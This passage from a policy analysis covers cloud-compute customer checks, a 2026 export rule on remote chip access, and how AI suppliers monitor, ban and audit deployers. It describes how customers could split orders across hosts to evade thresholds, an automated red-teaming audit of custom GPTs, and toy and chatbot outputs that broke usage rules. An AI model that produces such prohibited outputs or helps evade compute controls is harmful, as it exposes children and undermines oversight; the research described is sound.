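The US government first tried to make cloud hosts check their customers as a defence against hacking. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US hosts verify the identity of foreign account holders. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. In a 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan supported the order's initial threshold of 10²⁶ training operations because it left out existing models but would catch the next generation. They also wanted the reports to cover models with other dangerous abilities.

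Commerce proposed rules to carry out both orders in January 2024. The rules would have required US hosts and their foreign resellers to run a "customer identification program" to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners. They would also have let Commerce order hosts to restrict foreign customers, or whole jurisdictions, with a record of using US cloud services for malicious hacking.

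The proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's procedure, because it covered a foreign bakery renting space for its website as well as a foreign AI laboratory. According to Heim and colleagues, critics said that the identity checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make US hosts less competitive. Unlike Egan and Heim's procedure, the proposal left out American customers. Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report their own large training runs and safety test results, but it set out no way to verify the reports.

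Commerce had not finalised the rules when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports but left in place Trump's 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks.

### The rule of November 2026

The next attempt used export law. The United States already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but not to rent them the same chips in a third country such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

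BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap when it took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides each application on its merits. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for an online shop or posts for a social network.

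The duty continues after the chips are sold. If an overseas data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator may need a licence for the new use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even if they took no part in the original purchase.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked data centres, which share resources, balance work and copy data between them as a unified whole. A host with 400 H100s serving Chinese customers in Thailand and another 400 in Brazil is below the limit at each site, but exceeds it if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that hosts with several sites consider separating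 the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule depends on what the supplier knows, but it does not encourage suppliers to stay ignorant. US export regulations treat a company as knowing a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness when the company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Asking no questions therefore leaves a host in a worse position under this rule than it leaves a model supplier facing an aiding-and-abetting claim.

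Data centres that already provided this much computing power to covered companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing future access to US chips. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for industry comments, and considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

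### How many chips the threshold allows

Total processing performance, or TPP, combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. It is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

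Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed but halves the length, so the result hardly changes. The threshold in H100s is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre exceeds the limit at its 759th chip, which is about 95 servers with eight chips each. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates an earlier BIS rule's quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is 15,800 TPP per chip, which gives a similar threshold of about 760 chips under the new limit. Nvidia's B200 is faster, with a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit.

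This threshold is far lower than the one in Executive Order 14110. Heim and colleagues estimated that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so 758 of them would take well over a decade. The 2023 order counted the calculations in a finished training run, whereas TPP measures the computing capacity available at any one time. A host can so apply the 2026 test when a customer places an order, without waiting for a total to build up.

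The threshold is still far above what a toymaker needs. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 758 chips costs about $16.6 million a year. A toymaker that spends $30,000 a year rents the equivalent of less than one and a half chips year-round.

### What a safety condition would add

Under the 2026 rule, whether a host needs a licence therefore depends on where the customer's owners are and how much computing power the customer gets. A host needs a licence to serve a Shanghai laboratory that tests its models thoroughly, but not to rent ten times as many chips to a careless laboratory in Texas. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export restrictions. Nationality is a reasonable test for that purpose, but a weak indicator of whether a product is safe.

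A safety condition would apply to the Texas laboratory too. Before renting it a large cluster, a host could ask for evidence that the laboratory had met a security standard and had arranged for someone with access to the finished model to test it. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts could also require proof of government approval before a developer puts a highly capable model on the market. The host would only have to check that a document was genuine and current, which would make the host a bouncer in Kraakman's terms.

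Making cloud hosting conditional on safety practices could work well for large customers. A developer that needs tens of thousands of connected chips can't easily find them elsewhere, so losing its host would seriously disrupt its work. Hosts also have few enough customers of this size to know each one. The condition would also apply to developers of open-weight models while they still depend on a host.

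A host's condition would have much less effect on the toymaker with one or two chips. The host would have to base the condition on the product's use, because the toymaker will never reach a threshold based on scale. It could ask at sign-up whether the product was for children and, if so, request a test report. But a toymaker can move a small open-weight model to another host cheaply, so the threat of losing one host would rarely outweigh the cost of the safety work. Even if a law imposed the same condition on every host, the toymaker could buy its own server.

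### Splitting the work and owning the hardware

Customers may try to stay below any threshold. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, bank customers divided large sums into smaller ones. An AI developer could similarly open several accounts, rent from several hosts, or train a model partly at one host and partly at another.

Egan and Heim argue convincingly that splitting a training run across several hosts to avoid checks would be slow and hard to arrange. A large run works best on chips in one place with very fast connections, and developers have to order thousands of scarce chips in advance. A host should also be able to recognise when one company holds several accounts with it. Moving a half-trained model from host to host is harder to detect if each host counts only the total computing it supplies. Heim and colleagues therefore want hosts to measure the rate of computing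 as well, as the TPP threshold does.

A customer can stay under a rate limit by splitting its order among unconnected hosts. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of four such hosts, it has 2,000 chips, but no single data centre or linked group provides more than the threshold of 758. Hosts could find such customers by comparing lists through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two hosts learn which customers they share without revealing the others. Egan and Heim acknowledge that competition law may restrict such sharing and ask for official guidance. Heim and Egan also propose that hosts report to Commerce every six months how much computing power they sell to each region, which would show a suspicious rise in small orders even if no host could explain it.

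A company that owns its data centres has no outside host to check it. Google builds its own, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their hosts, as OpenAI does with Microsoft and Anthropic does with Amazon. Heim and colleagues point out that when a host and a developer both profit from rapid progress, they have an unusually strong incentive to agree on false reports. The researchers would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, and add outside inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for data centres. A register of chip sales would help the government find large private clusters.

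Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Such measures are workable for buildings of that size but not for a server in a toymaker's office, and a register that tracked every such server would cost far more than the information was worth.

### Privacy, cost and foreign distrust

Hosts promise not to read customers' data, and some sell services designed to make reading it impossible. Egan and Heim's procedure lets hosts keep that promise because it relies on bills, chip types and network layouts that the host already knows. But it still gives the host the home addresses and identity numbers of customers' staff and owners. That intrusion is easier to defend for a few dozen large companies than for every foreign customer, as the 2024 proposal would have required.

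The cost of checks also depends on the threshold. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they check millions of ordinary customers. Egan and Heim propose checking only companies that could afford to train something like GPT-4, which would cost an estimated $50 million. Even a $50,000 investigation would add 0.1% to that cost.

The number of checks would grow if the threshold stayed the same. Egan and Heim reported that the computing power used in training was doubling every six to 12 months. If it doubled every year, a threshold equal to today's largest training run would be an eighth of the largest run in three years' time. Raising the threshold would keep costs down, but better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower it. Egan and Heim recommend regular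 reviews by government and industry.

Under the 2026 rule, even honest large customers without Chinese owners have to prove who owns them, because a host can't tell which customers have Chinese owners until it has investigated them. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (February 2026), published before the rule, already described officials as expecting due diligence from data centres in exchange for access to controlled technology.

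Foreign customers may worry more about what a US host tells the US government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. European courts have twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States. If only US hosts had to investigate and report customers, some customers would move to hosts elsewhere, and the riskiest customers would have the most reason to move.

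Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts could report to the government of the customer's own country when that country is an ally. Egan and Heim propose an international body modelled on the one that sets anti-money-laundering standards. The 2026 rule instead relies on controlling the chips. It applies to data centres anywhere that use the covered chips, so a Chinese company gains nothing by moving from an American host in Singapore to a local one with the same Nvidia hardware. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with US headquarters that file monthly reports.

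The new rule closes the easy route but may strengthen the reasons for distrust. In 2023 Heim and Egan advised against restricting whole countries. They feared that China would speed up work on its own chips and that customers would move to less regulated hosts, leaving the United States with less control and information. They proposed barring only named companies of concern from renting above the threshold, since a host can cut off access to rented chips at any time. The new rule covers every company headquartered in the listed countries, though BIS could apply it more selectively through case-by-case licences.

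### From training to running models

Egan and Heim designed their procedure for training and left inference, the running of a finished model, for later work, but deployers mostly do inference. A toymaker using an open-weight model may never train anything, and one that buys API access may not be the cloud host's customer. The host would then check only the company selling the access, unless that company had to pass on its own customers' details.

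Hosts can probably recognise large-scale inference. Heim and colleagues argue that the amount of computing power still indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work, which matters if the model is capable of serious harm. The 2026 rule already covers inference because BIS wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training.

But inference is much easier than training to split across hosts. Copies of a model can answer different users without communicating with one another, so a company can run 100 copies at each of ten hosts and lose little speed. The best reply to the objection about splitting is that training needs one large connected cluster, and this doesn't apply to inference.

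The size of a deployment is also a poor guide to the risk from an ordinary product. Heim and colleagues suggest other triggers for closer checks on deployed systems, including whether a system uses customers' voices or images, how much access it has to the outside world, and whether it can act with little supervision. A talking toy would trigger a check for using voices on its first day of sale, even if it ran on a single chip. The host would have to ask the toymaker whether the toy uses customers' voices, because hosts don't read the recordings.

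## Monitoring deployers and cutting them off

Once a toymaker has an account, its supplier still has to notice any breach of the terms and decide whether to act on it. In the deterrence model, p is the chance that the supplier both notices a breach and acts on it.

### How breaches come to light

Suppliers rely first on software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among the company's tools. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known illegal images, so it misses anything new. A classifier can catch new material because it estimates whether a text or image belongs to a category such as harassment or self-harm. OpenAI's staff may then review what the software flags.

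The same instructions for lighting a match can be harmless in a camping app and dangerous from a talking teddy bear. A classifier can treat the two cases differently only if the supplier has recorded that the account belongs to a toymaker.

Counting violations by account works for individuals but can also mislead when the account belongs to a deployer. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's history of violations. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks a rule, a company with a million conversations a month will collect about 100 flags. A hobbyist with 500 conversations will probably collect none, even if the hobbyist's violation rate is ten times higher. OpenAI lets API customers attach a scrambled identifier for each of their users, which helps it trace a flag to one person rather than the whole app.

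OpenAI also employs investigators who search particular services for specific kinds of abuse, such as fraud. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations. Some account holders had posed as a dating agency or law firms. Such people use a chatbot to deceive others, which is a different problem from a business selling an unsafe product.

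The remaining source is complaints from outside. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which the campaign group's researchers used the account of a 13-year-old in Ireland to send 20 reports about harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's reporting form. Two weeks later, OpenAI had replied to one, without indicating which. It may have acted on others without replying. A parent who is worried about a toy first has to find out whose model it uses in order to know where to complain.

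### From a warning to an appeal

When a user's violations accumulate, OpenAI's system automatically warns the user that the account may be closed. If the violations continue, OpenAI may block the user from one service or terminate the account. It can terminate an account outright for serious violations such as uploading child sexual abuse material. OpenAI said in the 2024 report that trained staff had typically reviewed the individual violations behind a termination, and that a person also reviewed any appeal.

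Anthropic may likewise warn customers, or suspend or terminate their access. People who think a ban is wrong can appeal by logging in to Claude with the banned account and filling in a form, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

These steps suit individuals better than businesses. Closing a student's account takes a chatbot away from one person, but closing a toymaker's account may disable every toy that depends on it. A supplier could instead stop the toymaker from activating new toys and give it 30 days to repair the old ones. OpenAI has intermediate steps for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure with written instructions and can publish in its GPT Store. It can take a custom GPT off the store's front page, remove it from the store, or restrict it to the person who made it. For accounts in general, OpenAI mentions "limiting access" but doesn't explain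 what that would involve.

### Ban and appeal figures

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That is almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the second half of 2025 and more than 16 times the 690,000 for the first half of that year.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 10.6% of the number appealed. In the previous six months it overturned 1,700 bans out of 52,000 appeals, or 3.3%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. Its rate is still well below that of online platforms in the EU, which reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission, though those decisions concerned posts as well as accounts.

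Few banned users appeal, so the number of wrongful bans is hard to estimate. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of all bans. If the people who didn't appeal had cases as good as those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably much lower, because people who open false accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. Estimating q, the risk that a compliant deployer loses access by mistake, would require separate figures for business customers, but Anthropic doesn't separate them from individuals.

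OpenAI's figures are even less useful for this purpose. Its *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, compared with Anthropic's 15,079. But one user can prompt several reports, and a report doesn't mean the user was banned. OpenAI also publishes some enforcement data for the EU. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the services covered as ChatGPT, its search tool, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. The list doesn't include the API, which a toymaker would use. The data also counts warnings as suspensions, so adding up the suspensions would exaggerate how many users lost access.

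Google and Microsoft do not seem to publish comparable totals for Gemini or Azure's AI services. The public therefore can't tell how many businesses any of the four companies has cut off.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, suggests that this secrecy is common. It scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed the criteria and the list of companies. Developers were especially secretive about what happens after release, including how people use their models and with what effects. A supplier could provide much of the missing information in a short table showing how many business customers it warned, suspended and reinstated, which rules they broke, and who first noticed the violations.

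### An audit of custom GPTs

Custom GPTs should be among the easiest products for OpenAI to police, because it runs them on its own service, holds their instructions and reviews them before they enter the store. OpenAI prohibits custom GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reported that a search for "girlfriend" brought up several chatbots tagged with that word.

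Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, got similar results from the same search and then tested custom GPTs systematically. They used keywords to find romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs, corresponding to OpenAI's rules on companionship, privacy and academic dishonesty. They found 821 and could test 782. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five direct requests that matched the GPT's description and invited it to break the relevant rule. GPT-4o then judged the answers against a more detailed version of the rule, and a GPT failed if any of its five answers broke it.

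By this standard, 459 of the GPTs, or 58.7%, broke a rule. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Since the researchers searched for GPTs that were likely to test these rules, the overall rate doesn't apply to the rest of the store.

GPT-4o's judgements could also be wrong. The researchers compared them with one person's labels for 40 answers and found one disagreement, an accuracy of 97.5%. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be as high as 13%. Each GPT was judged on five answers, so if GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1.5% of acceptable answers, it would fail about 7% of GPTs whose answers were all acceptable. That is nearly the whole failure rate found for cybersecurity GPTs, but errors of that size can't explain the result for romantic GPTs.

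Much of the misbehaviour came from OpenAI's own model. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated 688 of the tests on GPT-4 without customisation, and the outcome was the same in 93% of them. Unmodified GPT-4 failed 53% of these tests, compared with 56% for the custom GPTs. One popular GPT, advertised for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request. Its maker could hardly have complied with OpenAI's rule on academic dishonesty by relying on the unmodified model. The comparison is less of an excuse for the romantic GPTs, because OpenAI's rule on those concerns what a GPT is for, and a general chatbot does not break it by playing along with a romantic request.

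Cost doesn't explain why OpenAI left so many in the store. The audit cost $10.06 in model fees, or just over one cent per GPT, whereas a human moderator spending five minutes on each would cost about $1.25 per GPT. At the audit's rate, OpenAI could test 100,000 GPTs for about $1,300.

The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI replied and directed them to a public form for reporting each GPT separately, which the researchers considered unfeasible for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone.

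Some practice requirements would be just as easy to check. OpenAI asks people who publish GPTs that send data to outside services to link to a privacy policy. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined 170 medical GPTs that can do this and found that only 73 had a policy that anyone could open. Seven linked to a policy for something unrelated. A simple program could find the dead links, but a person or a language model would have to read the policies that open.

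### Kumma's suspension and return

OpenAI acted much faster against FoloToy, the maker of the teddy bear Kumma. On November 13, 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund published its toy tests, which NYPIRG also released. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported that one of the four AI toys tested, Kumma, discussed sexual topics at length and introduced new ones itself.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies" within days of the PIRG report, OPB reported. FoloToy also withdrew all its AI toys. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company was conducting "an internal safety audit", according to CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025).

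Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month. FoloToy said it had spent a "full week" on review, testing and stronger safeguards. Reports differ on which model the bear then used. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 among the choices on the web page where owners pick a model. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when asked whether OpenAI had reinstated FoloToy. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that FoloToy's website said the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both could be accurate, since owners could choose between models.

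In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 despite the ban. It may have been using a new account or making a false claim. Landymore also raises the possibility that it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, in which case the advertising would have been wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not one of them. Deployers can get around bans, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a deployer has done so or is making a false claim about its product.

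FoloToy seems to have lost little more than a week or two of sales, though it also had to change the bear's software. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* describes a later PIRG test in which Kumma was safer. Landymore suspects that FoloToy's overhaul was mostly a switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. If so, children benefited from a better model, but FoloToy may be no more careful about testing than before. OpenAI could have demanded more, such as an independent test before letting FoloToy return, but it announced no such condition.

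### When a cloud host resells the model

A host that sells API access to another company's model can see more than a host that only rents out computers, because its systems receive the prompts and return the answers. Microsoft screens traffic to the OpenAI models it sells on Azure, and its staff may review flagged conversations, although some customers can get approval to opt out of human review. Amazon also screens for abuse automatically on its Bedrock service, but it tells customers that the companies whose models it sells can't see their prompts.

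The privacy promise keeps the company that wrote the rules from seeing evidence that someone has broken them. Anthropic, for example, says it scans uploads for child abuse images on its "first-party services". If a customer uses Claude through another company's cloud, Anthropic may depend on that company to detect such images.

Usually it is the host that can act against a deployer, since it holds the deployer's account. The developer can press the host to enforce the rules, but the agreements between them are mostly private, so a toymaker's customers can't tell whether the developer or the host is responsible. Each company's ban covers only its own accounts unless the two share their decisions.

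### Cutting off a government

Microsoft showed in 2025 that a host can enforce a use restriction without reading the customer's data. Its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

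Microsoft opened a new review after the August report. Its investigators examined only the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. These records showed how much storage Israel's defence ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought, and they supported parts of the report. On September 25 Brad Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers.

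Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, so the cut-off was narrow. It may also have come too late to stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

Google and Amazon may have given up the power to do what Microsoft did. They provide cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported, from leaked documents, that the contract bars both companies from suspending the government's access even if the government breaks their terms of service. Google has said that the government agreed to follow Google's terms and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

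If the report is right, the terms still prohibit certain uses, but the government doesn't risk being cut off for them. L in the deterrence model is then close to zero, however well Google and Amazon monitor the account. A customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars might be able to negotiate such a clause, though few toymakers could.

### Hosts of "nudify" sites

A host can also keep serving a customer that openly advertises its purpose. Nudify sites use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, usually without their consent. Lakatos reviewed 85 of these sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (2025), written for Indicator, which covers online deception. Based on the sites' source code, Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery (storing copies of pages close to visitors) for 62 of them. Google let visitors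 to 53 of the sites log in with a Google account.

These traces don't show where the AI models were running. But Amazon, Cloudflare and Google didn't need to see the models or any private data to find out what the sites were selling, because anyone can open their home pages.

Later in the year, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) looked at ten of the most popular sites, which together received more than 10 million visits in October. Five used Cloudflare's services, and six let visitors log in through Google. The samples differ too much to show whether the companies had become stricter, but they were still serving some of the best-known sites.

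ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that nudify sites depend on highly concentrated infrastructure and that a small number of connected groups often run them. A few hosts could therefore disrupt many sites at once. But ISD also found that these groups share hosting, branding and legal arrangements in ways that help them evade enforcement, so hosts would have to identify the group behind a site and keep tracking it after the site moved. Payment companies can also put pressure on sites, as when a card processor dropped the model-sharing site Civitai in 2025.

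### Who found the breach

Outsiders discovered the problem in nearly all of these cases. PIRG found what Kumma was saying and which toys were said to use Gemini. Academics found the custom GPTs, and journalists found the Israeli unit's recordings and the nudify sites' hosts. The cases that suppliers discovered themselves and published mostly involve people who misuse a chatbot for fraud or propaganda, or who threaten the supplier's business, as with the false accounts that Anthropic said were used to copy Claude.

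The public record probably exaggerates the pattern, because PIRG and the Guardian publish what they find, while a supplier that notices a careless toymaker and closes its account has no reason to announce it. Outsiders cannot work out the true share without figures from the suppliers.

Still, outsiders have an advantage with consumer products, because they can use a toy as a child would. A supplier could do the same. OpenAI could have bought a Kumma for $99. At that price, buying one of each of the 400 children's products in the earlier example of sign-up checks would cost about $40,000.

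### Protecting researchers from bans

Strict enforcement can remove some of the people who find breaches. Rodriguez and colleagues sent custom GPTs thousands of requests designed to draw out forbidden answers. When a provider adds up violations by account, such research looks like determined abuse. Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had been testing whether its image generator would reproduce images from well-known films.

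In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the threat of losing an account or being sued discourages independent research. They considered companies' own access programmes a poor substitute because a company can choose researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter in support.

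The proposal combines a legal safe harbour with a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who research its models in good faith and follow set rules for reporting flaws. Software companies often make a similar promise to people who look for security holes. The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, so that it doesn't choose its own critics. Alternatively, it could let suspended researchers appeal, and decide their appeals quickly and with reasons.

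A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Companies can deal with much of this problem by vetting people in advance, and by judging them on whether they reported a flaw privately and allowed time to fix it, or used it to steal data. Companies would still have to decide difficult cases, and Longpre and colleagues objected to policies that let the company alone define good faith. For research into the most dangerous capabilities, such as biological weapons, a company could reasonably require prior approval.

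A deployer may skip safety work if outside researchers are no longer looking for breaches. Suppose a toymaker's safety work costs $200,000 a year, and it would lose $2 million if its supplier cut it off. The supplier has a 5% chance of catching a breach by itself, and outside researchers independently have a 10% chance of finding it. If the supplier acts on what they report, the combined chance is 14.5% and the expected loss from skipping the work is $290,000, so the work is worthwhile. Without the researchers, the expected loss falls to $100,000, and the toymaker saves money by skipping the work.

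A model supplier's safe harbour doesn't stop the toymaker from suing a researcher or closing their account, so the supplier could require deployers to offer the same protection to people who test their products. Unlike most practice requirements, this one would be easy to verify, because the promise would have to appear in the deployer's public terms.

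## Rights to audit a deployer

An audit right is a contract term that lets a supplier inspect a deployer's records, systems or premises. A supplier needs one to see evidence held in the deployer's own files. For example, a researcher who buys a talking toy can find out what it says to a child, but not whether the toymaker tested it before launch or what the company did when parents complained.

### What an audit clause has to settle

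A clause stating only that the supplier "may audit" its customer is likely to cause a dispute the first time the supplier tries. The clause should first specify what triggers an audit, such as a scheduled date, a serious complaint or the supplier's own decision. If only an accident can trigger an audit, it will come after someone has been harmed. A supplier that can audit whenever it likes can use audits to harass the customer or look for its commercial secrets.

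The notice period matters because a deployer given a month to produce its test records could use that time to write records it never kept. An auditor may need an appointment to read the deployer's files, but can test a public app unannounced.

Audit rights have to cover the deployer's contractors. Otherwise an auditor who asks about age checks may learn that another company carries them out and has no duty to answer questions. A flow-down clause can extend the audit duties to those contractors.

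The parties also have to agree on who audits and who pays. A supplier's own staff know the model well, but may work on a product that competes with the deployer's. An outside firm may favour whichever company hires it. Confidentiality terms must protect users' conversations and the deployer's code, and state whether the auditor may report its findings to a regulator. The clause needs one remedy for a failed audit and another for refusing to let the auditor in, because otherwise a careless deployer will refuse the audit to avoid the consequences of failing it.

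### What suppliers' contracts contain

In its guidance, Anthropic tells companies that make products for minors to expect periodic audits, but its commercial terms contain no audit clause. The terms do require customers to answer reasonable requests for information, so Anthropic could ask a toymaker for test results and could probably suspend one that refused. It would struggle to insist on visiting the toymaker's office or interviewing its engineers. The terms also require each party to destroy the other's confidential information on request, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. A toymaker could therefore hand over its test records and later ask Anthropic to delete them.

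OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 give the company no right to audit API customers, and neither do the sections on customers' duties and suspension in its services agreement of May 2025. That agreement does let a customer ask OpenAI once a year for the latest independent audit reports on OpenAI's security.

Technology companies write detailed audit clauses when their revenue is at stake. Microsoft's standard enterprise licensing terms have long let it send an independent auditor, on 30 days' notice, to check whether a customer has paid for all the software it uses. If unlicensed use reaches 5%, the customer pays for the audit and buys the missing licences at 125% of the list price. A supplier could use the same structure for safety audits, with penalties triggered by failed tests instead of unlicensed use.

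No model supplier appears to have publicly described auditing a deployer's safety work. FoloToy conducted its own "internal safety audit" after OpenAI suspended it. Suppliers may have stronger audit rights in private contracts with large customers, and would have little reason to publicise an audit that went well.

Suppliers may also worry that a right to inspect will become a legal duty to inspect. *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009) suggests that careful drafting can prevent that. Workers at foreign factories argued that Wal-Mart owed them protection because its contracts with the factories included labour standards and a right to inspect. A US appeals court held that Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect without promising to use it. But anything a supplier learns from an inspection could still count against it, as Google's research did in *Garcia*, so its lawyers may prefer that it hold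 an audit right but never use it.

### Audit rights over data processors and technology suppliers

European law already requires audit rights in two kinds of contract. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that hires another, such as a payroll service, to handle personal data must reserve the right to audit it. The hired company, called a processor, must provide all the information needed to show that it complies with the article and allow inspections by the customer or an auditor the customer chooses.

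Article 28 doesn't specify the notice, frequency or price of an audit. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, lets the parties negotiate the cost but objects to clearly excessive fees. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* settles most of these questions in OpenAI's favour. The customer must pay the whole cost, sign a confidentiality agreement and minimise disruption, and may inspect only what it needs to confirm that OpenAI is handling its data as agreed. A toymaker that spends $30,000 a year on a model is unlikely to spend another $30,000 on inspecting OpenAI, so it will probably rely on the documents instead.

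The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is stricter. It has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. No other term may obstruct those rights, though the parties can agree on a substitute if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers.

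A large cloud host could not receive a separate inspection team from every bank it serves, so the EU rules allow pooled audits, in which several financial firms send one team. Firms may also use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, but for critical functions they can't rely on certificates alone indefinitely. A firm must check that the certificates cover the systems it uses, be able to ask for a wider scope, and keep the right to do its own audit.

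Both laws let customers audit their suppliers, whereas a model supplier auditing a toymaker would be inspecting its own customer. A small bank needs DORA because it could hardly persuade Amazon to open its data centres otherwise, but a model supplier writes its own terms and can add an audit clause. However, the supplier lacks the bank's incentive to audit, which is that the bank may suffer an outage itself if it overlooks a weakness at its cloud host. If the supplier finds that a toymaker is careless, it may have to give up a paying customer.

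Pooling would work well when model suppliers audit deployers. A toymaker that uses models from four suppliers could undergo one audit and send all four the report, much as a shop can show different card companies the same security assessment. Each supplier should still decide separately how to respond, to avoid an unlawful boycott.

### Do audits find the truth?

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system on 473 factories, conducted with the regulator.

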